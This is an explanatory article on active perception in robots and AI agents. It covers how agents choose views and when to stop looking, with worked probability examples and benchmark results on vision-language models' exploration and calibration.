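# Active perception in embodied agents: how controlling what they see affects learning and robustness

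## What does it mean for an agent to control what it sees?

Active perception means choosing actions partly for the information they will bring. A person does it when turning a jar to read the label. A robot needs it whenever its current camera view doesn't show something the task depends on. Researchers in robotics, computer vision and machine learning study active perception in embodied agents, which are robots or simulated characters whose sensors move with their bodies.

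*TAVIS* (Spigler, 2026) includes eight tests for robots that steer their own gaze. In one, a simulated humanoid torso is at a table with one object to its left, another to its right, and a coloured card between them. The robot has 20 seconds to lift the left-hand object if the card is red, or the right-hand one if it is green. It has two arms, a neck that turns and nods, and a head camera that covers about 70 degrees. The card and the objects shift by a few centimetres between episodes. The set-up also includes a comparison camera, fixed above the table, which can see the card without moving. For this explanation, suppose that the robot has only the head camera and that the card starts outside its view.

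### The perception-action loop

At each step the robot receives an observation, which consists of the camera image and usually proprioception (measurements of the robot's joint positions and posture). A policy, which is a rule usually implemented as a neural network, then maps what the robot has observed to its next movement. The movement changes the robot or its surroundings, and the next observation comes from that changed situation. In the card task, the first image shows a bare part of the table. The robot turns its neck, the next image contains a red card, and the robot extends its left arm.

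*Act, Sense, Act* (2026) separates the information-seeking action in this loop (the turn of the neck) from the decision that depends on the result (the choice of arm). Active perception needs both, since a robot that looked at the card but always reached left would gain nothing from looking. The paper contrasts this with passive perception, in which a static observation leads directly to an action. Longer tasks repeat the loop many times. *ActiveArena* (2026), a set of 35 simulated manipulation tasks, labels each recorded frame as search, anchor or action. Search acquires missing evidence, anchoring establishes or recovers a view that contains it, and action manipulates something or uncovers more to look at.

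Aiming a camera or adjusting its focus or exposure is usually the easiest way to change the view, because it leaves the scene unchanged. Moving the whole body takes more time and changes what the arms can reach. The survey *Active Visual Perception* (2025) points out that the distinction between aiming the camera and moving the body is less clear for wrist cameras, because aiming one also moves the hand.

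Sometimes no camera movement is enough, because one object blocks the view of another (occlusion). Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos (2017), in *Revisiting active perception*, imagine a robot that is making a Greek salad and cannot find the knife because it is behind a bowl. The robot can go round for another view or move things on the table. If the coloured card lay under a cup, the robot would have to lift the cup. Unlike turning the head, opening or removing something may disturb the scene in a way the robot cannot undo. But such actions can also reveal facts that images alone cannot. Bajcsy (1989), in *Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics*, argued that a robot with no prior knowledge of two touching objects cannot tell by sight whether they can be separated, and has to push or pull them to find out.

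### The probability of a trajectory

One run through the loop leaves a trajectory, written τ. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give its probability as a product for an agent that sees the full state of the world, and note that the formula extends to agents that see only observations. With the extension written out, it reads:

p(τ) = d₀(s₀) × ∏ₜ [ E(oₜ | sₜ) × π(aₜ | hₜ) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

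The state s is the complete situation: the card's colour, the positions of the objects and the robot's posture. The first factor, d₀, gives the probability of each starting state. The observation model, E, gives the probability of each image given the state, which includes the direction the head points. The policy, π, gives the probability of each action given the history h of observations and earlier actions. The environment's dynamics, T, describe how the state changes after an action. The symbol ∏ multiplies the bracket over all time steps. Adding up the probabilities over all the hidden states that could have produced the same observations and actions gives the trajectory distribution, which is the probability of each sequence of observations and actions under a given policy in a given environment.

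The agent controls only π. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) writes the same probability as two factors, one for the policy and one for the environment. This makes policies easy to compare, because the environment's factor cancels in the ratio of a trajectory's probabilities under two policies. Suppose policy A begins by turning towards the card in 90% of episodes, policy B does so in 10%, and the two behave identically afterwards. Any trajectory that begins with the turn is then nine times as probable under A as under B. If policy C never turns towards the card, every trajectory containing a picture of the card has probability zero under C, so collecting more episodes with C will not produce one.

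Changing an agent's policy changes the data it collects, even when the room, camera and task stay the same. During training, the policy determines which images the agent can learn from. During testing, agents with different policies will see different images of the same hundred table arrangements.

An image classifier, by contrast, does not control what it sees. Someone collects photographs of red and green cards, trains the classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. Its answer to one photograph has no effect on which comes next, and another classifier can be tested on exactly the same photographs. The usual theory assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every example, in training and in testing, is drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. In *From Machine Learning to Robotics*, Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021) call that assumption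 fundamentally untrue of the physical world, where an agent sees only part of a changing scene and causes some of the changes itself.

The difference also affects how useful a given accuracy is. Bajcsy and colleagues consider a detector that recognises knives with 90% success. That might be excellent for searching a photo library, but a robot that acted on every detection would handle the wrong object one time in ten. They would rather use the detector as a hint about where a knife may be, which the robot can then check.

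Unlike a classifier, a robot with a fixed camera influences the images it later receives, because its arms move objects. An active camera, whose pose the policy controls, gives the policy another way to affect its data. The policy can choose a view that misses things visible from another angle.

### Partial observability and the belief state

Before the robot turns its head, the image of the table looks the same whether the card is red or green. This is partial observability, where the current observation does not reveal everything the task depends on. The standard formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which adds a reward for good outcomes to the elements of the formula above.

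An agent in this condition can keep a belief state, which is its probabilities over the possible states of the world given everything it has observed so far. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which the agent maintains this belief from its history of observations and actions and then selects an action.

For the card, one number is enough. Let the robot start with a probability of 0.5 that the card is red, and suppose (the figures are only for illustration) that glare makes its camera misread the colour one time in ten. It turns its head and reads "red". Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each colour by the chance of that reading if the colour were true, then rescales so that the results add up to one:

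P(red | reading "red") = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

A second "red" reading would raise the probability to about 0.99 if the two errors were independent, but they might well not be. If a lamp causes the glare, another picture from the same angle will probably repeat the mistake, so the robot would do better to move its head first.

If the robot had looked at the bare table instead, the image would have been equally likely under either colour, so the formula would have left the belief at 0.5 however many pictures the robot took. The direction of the camera matters because it determines whether the possible states would produce different images.

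The arithmetic is easy here because the card keeps its colour throughout. In another of Spigler's tasks, a signal light turns from red to green after a random delay. The robot would first have to update its old belief using the dynamics T, to account for the chance that the light had changed since the last look, and then apply Bayes' rule to the new image.

Most neural policies do not calculate a belief explicitly. They receive recent observations, and any memory has to come from those or from the network's internal state. Spigler trained two kinds of policy, one that takes in a single frame and one that takes in two. With so short an input, the policy loses the card's colour soon after the card leaves the view, unless something else preserves it, such as an arm already moving left. ActiveArena's annotations, by contrast, keep a record of the informative frames after the target has left the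 view.

### How such a policy learns

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to train the policy to predict the demonstrated action. For TAVIS, a human operator wore a headset that displayed the robot's camera view, and turning the headset turned the robot's neck. The roughly 2,200 recorded episodes therefore include both looking and reaching. However, the operator's behaviour determines the training images, while the robot's own behaviour determines what it sees at test time, and this mismatch can cause small mistakes to compound.

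In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes the result and its reward, and uses that experience to update its policy so that it earns more reward. Levine and colleagues define the objective as the expected sum of rewards under the trajectory distribution, usually with later rewards counting for less. The data can shift during learning because each new version of the policy leads the agent to different situations. In the card task, a designer might reward only lifting the correct object. The agent would then earn nothing for the glance at the card itself, and would have to discover that glancing first leads to more reward later.

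A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large model that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. A VLA can learn by either method. Spigler used demonstrations to adapt π0, a VLA from 2024 with 3.5 billion parameters, and gave it an instruction that begins "Look at the card." Each time the program calls the model, the model predicts a short sequence of actions at once, called an action chunk, and the robot executes it before the next call. Here a chunk lasts 0.4 seconds, and new images don't affect the movement during that time. According to the 2025 survey, methods more recent than the VLAs of 2024 and earlier have begun to seek new observations in the middle of a task, for instance by adjusting the camera when something blocks the part of an object the robot means to grasp. Many systems still finish sensing before they start to manipulate.

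### Where the idea came from

In an unpublished manuscript, *On Exploratory vs. Performatory Manipulation*, the psychologist James J. Gibson (1963) classified hand movements by their intention: "The purpose is information in one case and achievement in the other." By this distinction, the turn of the robot's neck is exploratory and the lift is performatory. His book *The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems* (1966) extended the argument to all the senses. Gibson argued that animals obtain much of their stimulation by moving, so responses cause stimuli as well as the other way around, whereas psychologists had treated a stimulus as something imposed on a passive organism. He called this "active perception."

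Similar ideas predate Gibson. *Pre-Gibsonian observations on active touch* (2016) discusses his work on touch alongside German-language research that goes back to the early nineteenth century. Some of his contemporaries also explored these ideas. In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) still cite Held and Hein's 1963 experiment with kittens as evidence for learning by interaction.

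Engineers took up the idea for practical reasons. Bajcsy and colleagues trace it to the team behind Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. One member, Tenenbaum, wrote a dissertation on a vision system in which the computer adjusted the camera as part of recognising what was in front of it. Most researchers continued to analyse whatever pictures they were given. In *Active Perception*, Bajcsy (1988) wrote "We do not just see, we look" and objected to this "static analysis of passively sampled data."

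Bajcsy's 1989 report made the proposal more exact. An ordinary camera counted as "active" if the system changed its settings or position according to a strategy that depended on its interpretation of the data so far. The term did not refer to sending out a signal, as radar does. She argued that this approach went beyond simple control theory because the feedback included extracted features and recognised objects as well as raw measurements. In the card task, the neck would respond to a finding such as "card located, colour unclear".

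Recovering a surface's shape from its shading is an ill-posed problem for a passive observer, because the image does not determine a single stable answer. *Active Vision Revisited* (Aloimonos, 1993) recounts a result by Yiannis Aloimonos and colleagues, who called their approach active vision: several such problems become well-posed and linear when the observer controls the geometry of its own sensors. The movement supplies constraints that a passive observer has to assume. They were challenging David Marr's influential theory, which treated vision as constructing a complete and accurate representation of the scene. Aloimonos complained that Marr had left out the fact that all existing visual systems are active, and went on to argue for "purposive" vision, which recovers only what the task requires. The robot at the table, for example, needs the card's colour and can ignore its exact shape.

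*Reference Frames for Animate Vision* (Ballard, 1989) and *Animate vision* (Ballard, 1991) argue that controlling gaze vastly reduces the computation vision requires, once one considers the behaviour that vision serves. A system can use a low-resolution image if it can point the camera at whatever matters. Aloimonos repeats an estimate that the human brain would have to weigh about 30,000 pounds if the eye were as sharp everywhere as it is near the centre of gaze.

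This early work may not have departed far from passive image analysis. Fermüller and Aloimonos later judged that most of it still aimed to reconstruct the scene and used movement only to make reconstruction easier. Bajcsy's programme also assumed that designers could supply models of the sensors and an explicit statement of the task. A policy trained on demonstrations or rewards has to learn much of this from data.

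That makes the 2017 definition awkward to apply to learned systems. Bajcsy and colleagues define an active perceiver as one that knows why it wishes to sense, and then chooses what to perceive and how, when and where to do so. A control loop fixed in advance does not qualify. A cloned policy that swings the head to the same spot in every episode would be a doubtful case, even if its choice of arm depended on the card. A policy that kept searching when the card was not in its usual place would fit the definition much better.

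## How can an agent decide where to look and when to stop?

The robot at the card table has an easy choice, because only one direction contains anything useful. More often an agent has many possible views, each of which takes time, and it must compare them before seeing any. For each view, it can predict what the camera might show, how each possible observation would change its belief, and how valuable that change would be. Researchers usually measure this value by how much uncertainty the view removes or how much it improves the decision that follows.

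### Two ways to score a view

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a belief. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible states, in bits. If the card is equally likely to be red or green, the entropy is 1 bit. If the robot is 90% sure of red it is 0.47 bits, and at certainty it is zero. The expected information gain of a view is the average fall in entropy that it would bring. Yang, Wolpert and Lengyel (2016), in *Theoretical perspectives on active sensing*, give a formula that amounts to this:

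IG(a) = H(x | past) − Σ_z P(z | a, past) × H(x | past, z)

Here x is the hidden state, a is the looking action, z is the image that action might produce, and H is entropy. With a camera that reads the colour correctly 90% of the time, looking at the card gives the agent 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information on average, while looking at the bare table gives it none.

An easier way to compute the same quantity is to take the uncertainty about the next image and subtract the uncertainty that would remain if the agent already knew the state. A randomly flickering lamp makes the next image hard to predict, but knowing the card's colour would not help predict it, so the difference is zero. An agent that scored views only by their unpredictability would keep looking at the lamp, and some novelty rewards fail in the same way.

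The value of information is the expected rise in task payoff. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, score a belief by the expected payoff of the best decision the agent could make with it. The value of a view is then the average score after the view minus the score before it:

VOI(a) = Σ_z P(z | a) × max_d E[U(d, x) | z] − max_d E[U(d, x)]

Here, d is the final decision and U is its utility. If lifting the correct object has a utility of 1, the robot can expect 0.5 without looking and 0.9 after one look, so the look has a value of 0.4 before subtracting the penalty for looking.

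These two scores can rank views differently, most obviously when a view reveals irrelevant detail. If a shelf behind the robot could hold any of eight equally likely arrangements of books, turning around would gain 3 bits but add nothing to the payoff. Yang and colleagues suggest computing the entropy only over the variables that affect the reward, which removes this problem.

Even with that correction, information gain and the value of information can rank views differently. Suppose a key lies under one of four cups, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the robot may lift only one. A view from the left would show whether the key is under the first two cups or the last two. A view from the right would show only whether it is under the first cup. The left view gives more information, 0.97 bits compared with 0.88. But after the left view the robot still has to guess between two cups,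 so it finds the key half the time. After the right view it lifts the first cup if the key is there and the second cup otherwise, so it finds the key 60% of the time. The right view therefore has the higher value of information.

If the robot could look again before choosing, the left view might be the better start, because a further view that separated the cups within each pair would show which cup to choose. Information gain can therefore be a reasonable substitute for payoff when more looks will follow. It is also the natural score when somebody else will use the information. Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception*, describe a surveillance robot that reports suspicious activity to a human, who decides how to respond. The robot's designers may therefore have no payoff to put into the second formula.

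### Next-best-view planning

Robots often apply such scores through next-best-view planning. A typical version for a camera on a robot arm works like this:

1. The robot combines its depth images into a 3D map, marking each small cell as empty, occupied or unseen.
2. It proposes camera poses that the arm can reach.
3. For each pose, it predicts what the camera would reveal, for instance by tracing lines of sight through the map and counting the unseen cells they would reach.
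4. It subtracts a cost for the movement and goes to the pose with the highest score.
5. It takes a new image, updates the map and repeats, until the target is clear enough or no pose promises much.

Methods differ mainly in step 3. *A General One-Shot Multimodal Active Perception Framework for Robotic Manipulation* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several methods for grasping. Breyer and colleagues used occlusion to choose views, and their robot decided after each view whether to continue or grasp. Ma and colleagues sent the camera towards regions where the predicted grasps were uncertain, which is close to information gain. Zhang and colleagues predicted how good the grasps would look from a viewpoint the camera had not yet visited, which is closer to the value of information.

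Each round takes time and movement. Rescoring can also make the robot change its decision too often. *When to Make a Decision* (da Silva Barros, Kerzel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 system by Jauhri and colleagues could get stuck moving back and forth as it tried to switch targets.

Qin and colleagues do most of the scoring of camera views before deployment. In simulation, they placed a camera at 1,500 positions around each of 65 kinds of object and ran a grasp-prediction model on every image. They took the 800 best positions for each object, found the largest cluster among them, and used its centre as the target view. They trained a network on 17,000 simulated examples to predict the camera movement from a random starting pose to that target. In the real world, one such movement nearly doubled the grasp success rate in places such as cabinets, where the camera cannot look from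 above. The robot moves the camera only once before grasping, which saves time, but it cannot try another view if the new one is also blocked.

### Planning several looks ahead

Choosing the best next view is a greedy strategy, because it ignores what the agent could do afterwards. A planner that works with belief states can take later looks into account. For a POMDP, Satsangi and colleagues write the value of a belief b with t steps left as

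V_t(b) = max_a [ ρ(b, a) + Σ_z P(z | b, a) × V_{t−1}(b′) ]

The term ρ is the immediate reward, and b′ is the belief after taking action a and observing z. The planner works backwards from the last step. Every possible image leads to a new belief with its own best action.

In the card task, suppose red and green are equally likely, a correct choice earns a reward of 1, and each look is independently right 90% of the time but subtracts 0.02 from the reward. The robot's expected reward is 0.5 without looking and 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.88 with one look.

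Suppose the first reading is "red", so the belief in red is 0.9. A second reading will agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it agrees, the belief rises to 0.988 and the robot still chooses red. If it disagrees, which happens with probability 0.18, the belief falls back to 0.5 and the two choices are equally good. The expected payoff is 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as before the second look. No result would make the robot prefer green, so a second look on its own cannot improve the decision. It also carries a penalty of 0.02, so a greedy agent stops.

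The greedy calculation leaves out the third look. After a disagreement the robot is back where it began, and from there one more look is worth 0.88 rather than 0.5. Putting that figure into the equation gives 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.88 − 0.02 = 0.948, which is more than the 0.9 from stopping. Subtracting 0.02 for the first look leaves about 0.93 for the plan of looking twice, then a third time only if the readings disagree. The robot is then right 97.2% of the time and takes 2.18 looks on average.

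If the number of looks is unlimited, the best plan is to keep looking until one colour is two readings ahead. This plan has a value of about 0.94.

An agent that maximised information gain would not have stopped after one look, since the second gains another 0.21 bits. It would have no reason to stop later either, because expected information gain is never negative. Someone has to choose a stopping rule for it, such as how to weigh each bit against the effort of looking, a minimum expected gain, or a limit on the number of looks.

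The result also depends on the errors being independent. If glare caused the same mistake every time, the longer plan would be worth 0.9 − 0.04 = 0.86, less than a single look.

In this example, looking is only a means to a payoff. When the goal is to reduce uncertainty itself, the reward has to depend on the belief, and the model is called a ρPOMDP. A natural reward is the negative entropy of the belief, but many planners rely on a value function made of flat pieces, and entropy is curved. Satsangi and colleagues compare two solutions. One approximates the curve with flat pieces, and the other rewards the agent for correctly guessing the hidden state, so the reward depends on the state again. They prove that a problem in either form can be converted to the other without changing the policy's value.

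Other planners avoid the flat pieces by simulating possible futures from the current belief. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, adapted tree search, which spends most of its simulations on the branches that look promising. A single simulated state has no uncertainty to measure, so their program carries a group of states down each branch. It outperformed greedy methods in their experiments. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) introduced a planner for continuous spaces that keeps improving its answer until time runs out.

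### When is a greedy choice good enough?

Planning many steps ahead takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step. It therefore helps to know when an agent doesn't need to plan that far.

The best-known guarantee depends on the score having diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. For example, an extra sensor adds less in a building that already has many sensors than it would have added at the start. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) uses the classic result that if a submodular score also never falls as observations are added, choosing k observations greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for k observations.

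That result covers a set chosen in advance, whereas a robot sees each image before choosing the next view. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extended the guarantee to this case. Let Δ(e | ψ) be the expected benefit of observation e given the results ψ so far. The score is adaptive submodular if

Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all of ψ and possibly more. In words, learning more never makes a remaining observation more useful. If the benefit is also never negative, the greedy policy again earns at least 63% of what the best adaptive policy earns with the same number of observations. Their example places sensors one at a time, and each may turn out to be broken. The area covered by the working ones has the required property.

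The value of information is not always adaptive submodular. In the card task, the first look adds 0.4 to the payoff, the second adds nothing, and the third adds 0.072. The second look is useful only because it shows whether a third is needed. Information gain is not a safe substitute because, as Satsangi and colleagues note, nobody has shown that it is adaptive submodular in general.

Greedy choices can be far from optimal, as in this example adapted from *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010). A key is in one of 100 boxes, and a robot needs to know only whether the key is in the last one. Opening the last box answers the question. But a greedy rule that chooses boxes to eliminate as many possible locations as it can rates all the boxes equally, so the robot may open them in order, which takes about 50 tries on average.

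Measuring entropy over the two possible answers, instead of over all 100 locations, would fix this case, but the same paper constructs others where that rule also does badly, again because some tests are useful only in combination. The paper's own method considers every pair of possibilities that would lead to different answers, and picks the test expected to rule out the most such pairs, weighted by probability. Here it opens the last box immediately. Its expected cost is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the optimum, where p is the probability of the least likely possibility. With 100 equally likely boxes, that bound is about 10 times the optimum, much looser than the method's performance here.

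Without adaptive submodularity, a fast algorithm may not be able to get close to the best policy. Golovin and Krause describe "treasure hunting" problems, in which groups of observations jointly encode a location, and prove that under standard assumptions no fast algorithm can come close to the best policy on all of them. Besides adaptive submodularity, their guarantee assumes that observing something does not change it, which is false for a robot that lifts cups or pushes bowls aside.

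Planning ahead also helps when things move. Satsangi and colleagues used data from cameras in a shopping mall, where a system could process only some of the video streams at each moment. Their planner chose the cameras within each moment greedily but looked ahead across moments. It beat a fully greedy baseline and nearly matched slower planners with a fraction of the computation. It seems sensible for many robots to choose greedily where returns diminish and to plan ahead where one look prepares for another.

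### What if the agent is wrong about its own camera?

All these calculations use the agent's own estimate of how reliable its observations are. Suppose glare cuts the true accuracy in the card task to 60%, but the robot still assumes 90% and the errors remain independent.

| Plan | Expected result at 90% accuracy | Actual result at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose without looking | 0.50 | 0.50 |
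| One look | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Two looks, and a third if they disagree | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Continue until one colour leads by two | 0.94 | 0.62 |

The robot that takes up to three looks expects 0.93 but gets 0.60. When its first two readings agree, it is 98.8% confident but right only 69% of the time.

Most of this loss comes from the worse camera, and little comes from stopping at the wrong moment. Even a robot that knew the camera's true accuracy could earn at most 0.62 under the same conditions, so the three-look plan falls short of the best possible result by less than 0.02. Overestimating the camera's accuracy would matter more if each look subtracted less from the reward. At 0.005 per look, a robot that assumed 90% accuracy would stop at a lead of three and earn 0.73, while waiting for a lead of six would earn 0.79.

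The robot loses more when it has a better alternative. Suppose it could move out of the glare, at a penalty of 0.10, and restore 90% accuracy. Moving and then taking up to three looks would be worth 0.83, so it loses 0.23 by staying put. But if it already assumes that it reads the card with 90% accuracy, it finds no reason to move or to ask a person for help.

The robot isn't calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Two readings should disagree 18% of the time at 90% accuracy, but at 60% they disagree 48% of the time. A robot that counted these disagreements over many episodes could notice that something was wrong with its camera.

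### Testing the decision to stop

Embodied question answering tests, among other things, whether an agent can decide when to stop. Das and colleagues (2018) introduced the task, in which a simulated agent starts somewhere in a house and explores until it can answer a question about an object, such as a car. In 2024 researchers applied vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text, to the task. OpenEQA, by Majumdar and colleagues, was a benchmark for such models. *Explore until Confident*, by Ren and colleagues, calibrated a VLM's confidence on held-out examples so that a robot could stop exploring once the confidence was high enough. The models in both works are now outdated, but when to stop is still an open question.

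*ESI-Bench* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made the task more physical. Its 3,081 simulated problems include deciding whether one object fits inside another and whether two things touch. An agent can walk, turn, pick things up or pour them out for up to 30 steps, then answers and states its confidence. When exploring for themselves, GPT-5 answered 51.6% of the problems correctly, Gemini 3.1 56.9%, and people 75.3%.

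The researchers also showed the models the images from a known good route, which raised GPT-5's score on the containment problems from 42.5% to 95%. GPT-5 could interpret the right views but had not found them. Providing more images did not make up for poor selection, since 30 images from a random route sometimes lowered the score. However, even with the good views, GPT-5 reached only 26% on judging geometric arrangements, such as whether three objects form an equilateral triangle.

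Hong and colleagues found that the models tended to stop after a few steps with high confidence, although they were prompted not to answer without enough evidence. In one case, a model had to say whether an object was a cupboard or a piano. It guessed cupboard, moved backwards and to the left, and became more confident in the wrong answer without trying a view that could have corrected it. People obtained a view that could separate the competing answers in 62.7% of episodes, compared with 31.5% for Gemini and 28.7% for GPT-5. People changed their answer in 41.3% of episodes, compared with 18.9% for Gemini and 16.4% for GPT-5.

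The figures support Hong and colleagues' conclusion that models cling to their first impression less clearly than they may seem to. For every 100 episodes with a separating view, people changed their answer in about 66, Gemini in 60 and GPT-5 in 57. Those ratios are close, and much of the difference in changed answers could arise because the models rarely looked in the right place and so had less reason to reconsider.

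The software around a model also affects when it stops. According to *EviSeek* (2026), the standard agent for this benchmark can stop once its reported confidence reaches 0.80 and it passes task-specific checks, which may include a minimum amount of exploration. This threshold works only if the reported confidence is calibrated; the robot with the 60% camera, for example, would pass it after one look.

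*New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026) provides more direct evidence that models fail to respond to what they have seen. It tested six open models on pairs of physics problems that differed in one detail. That detail changed the correct action, which was either to answer or to request a particular further experiment. The models often chose the same action for both problems. The problems were idealised and allowed at most one extra experiment, so the results provide little evidence about long searches. But they show that a model can get a fair overall score without adjusting its choice to the evidence.

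### Do current models know that they have not seen enough?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed answer in *Seeking in Space*. In November 2026, they tested 23 VLMs on photographs from 72 real indoor scenes, linked so that a model could step or turn from one photograph to another. Each episode began with a single view and several questions about distances and directions. The model had 40 steps, kept the starting image and its eight most recent images, and could reply that it could not determine an answer. For 63 of the 962 questions in the main results, the researchers had removed every view of the relevant object, so declining to answer was the only correct response.

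Each model was compared with a random walk and with the shortest route that showed all the evidence. Five of the six proprietary models found all the evidence significantly more often than a random walk of the same length, by up to 33.5 percentage points. Of the 17 open-weight and specialist models, 12 did significantly worse than the random walk because they turned on the spot or went back and forth between a few views.

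Few models stopped at a good time. Anthropic's Claude models typically answered after 11 to 17 steps and never used the whole budget. Longer searches would probably have found more, since even a random walk saw all the evidence in 36.7% of episodes after 20 steps and in 56.2% after 40. OpenAI's GPT models continued until the limit forced them to answer, but GPT-6 Luna saw only 16 different views in 38 steps. With lower reasoning effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 stopped even earlier, typically after 9 steps instead of 13, and its score dropped by 5 points.

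The proprietary models also differed greatly in their willingness to decline:

| Model | Overall score | Answerable questions attempted | Score on those attempts | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 100% | 79.2% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.7% | 87.4% | 81.5% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.2% | 95.3% | 67.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 55.1% | 60.8% | 87.1% | 84.1% |
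| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 45.2% | 79.2% | 56.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.3% | 72.4% | 55.3% | 44.4% |

A model that often declines to answer may not be detecting missing evidence. GLM-4.6V, an open-weight model, declined about 30% of answerable questions whether or not the evidence was in view. Terra came closest to declining only when it lacked the evidence. When Sol, Luna and Haiku had never found the evidence for an answerable question, they declined only 32% to 42% of the time.

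Opus did best overall but never declined an unanswerable question after exploring. In 37.4% of its episodes, it noted that it had not seen an object but answered anyway, and in one case it wrote that two of its answers "are guesses". Guessing made sense under this scoring because few questions were unanswerable, and on the rest a wrong answer scored no worse than declining.

If the penalty for a wrong answer were about 1.1 times the reward for a right one, Terra would overtake Opus on these figures (counting all lost credit as error). For a robot about to pour a liquid or lift a glass, a mistake could easily warrant that penalty.

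The models can detect an extreme lack of evidence. When Liu and colleagues gave Terra and Haiku only the starting image and allowed them to decline, Terra attempted 1.4% of the answerable questions and Haiku 6.8%. Deciding whether to answer is harder when a search has found some of the evidence. Terra also declined many questions whose evidence it had seen earlier but no longer had in its context, so some of its refusals reflected limited memory.

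For robots that also manipulate objects, da Silva Barros and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that looking, inspecting, asking and acting be options in a single decision. A robot asked to collect all the mugs in a room could go round a vase that blocks its view, open a cupboard, ask the user whether there are more mugs, or start collecting. It would compare these options by how much relevant uncertainty each should remove, and by cost and risk, and would act once its confidence passed a threshold. The design has no results yet. The planned tests will check whether the robot avoids acting on low-confidence predictions. They would also need to include cases in which its vision system is confident but wrong, because the robot could pass the confidence threshold and act on those errors.

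## Do agents learn better from data they gather themselves?

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether an animal has to control its own movement to learn to see. They reared kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked freely, while a mechanical linkage carried the other, which could not walk by itself, so that it received equivalent visual stimulation. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a surface with a shallow side and an apparent drop. The active kittens distinguished the two sides, but the passive ones showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that self-generated movement is crucial for developing visually guided behaviour.

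In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether passive kittens could see the drop but had become too inhibited to respond to it. They let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it was a passenger. The same kitten later passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed with the second, which general inhibition cannot explain.

Other researchers had trouble replicating the 1963 result, and in 1988 Walk and colleagues suggested that the passive kittens had paid less attention. They gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Like the passive kittens, these kittens could not walk, but the ones that paid more attention learned to discriminate depth, so walking was probably not essential. They could still move their heads and choose what to watch, though, so the result does not show that a wholly passive animal would learn.

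The carousel is still useful as an experimental design. An agent that picks its own views may learn more only because it picks better ones. Held and Hein tried to keep the views equal, so that any difference in learning had to come from being in control, or from something that goes with control, such as attention.

### The same experiment with neural networks

In a computer experiment, an active and a passive learner can receive exactly the same experience. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) did this in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using pairs of networks learning to play Atari video games. Each network estimated the value of every available action, meaning the total future reward the agent could expect after taking it. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.

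The active and passive agents' networks had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting weights. Only the active agent played during training. A replay buffer stored its most recent million steps, and both networks trained on identical batches from that buffer in the same order. The passive agent played only in tests, and it did not learn from them.

Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that was sufficient for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents' networks rated different actions highest in more than 75% of the recorded situations, on average. Their value estimates tended to be similar for the actions the active agent usually took, and less similar for the alternatives.

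To see how this can happen, imagine two robots that each start with one mistaken belief. The active robot overestimates the value of looking at the ceiling, so it looks up, gains nothing and lowers its estimate. The passive robot overestimates the value of looking at the floor. Its partner never looks there, so the shared data contain nothing to correct the mistake, and the passive robot stares at the floor as soon as someone lets it act. (The Atari agents had no camera to steer, so the experiment concerns control of actions in general.)

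Starting from a good policy did not solve the problem. In another version of the experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues trained an agent normally, froze it, and then trained a copy on data from the frozen agent's play. The copy started with the same policy as the frozen agent, so it only had to maintain its performance, but that performance collapsed in all but the easiest games.

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) offers a partial explanation. In networks of this kind, a single update on 32 recorded steps changes the preferred action in a significant proportion of situations. An agent that is playing soon experiences the consequences of a harmful change and can reverse it. The copy kept receiving data from a policy that had not changed, so its new mistakes never appeared in that data.

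### What causes the failure?

Ostrovski and colleagues considered three possible causes: bootstrapping, poor data coverage, and the way neural networks generalise.

Bootstrapping means training a network towards a target that includes an estimate of its own. After an action that brings reward r and leads to situation s′, the target for that action's value is

r + γ × Q̄(s′, a*)

Here a* is the action the network currently rates highest in s′, Q̄ is the value that a slightly older copy of the network gives that action, and γ makes later rewards count less. If the network overestimates the value of a*, the error enters the target and spreads to the estimated values of actions that lead to s′.

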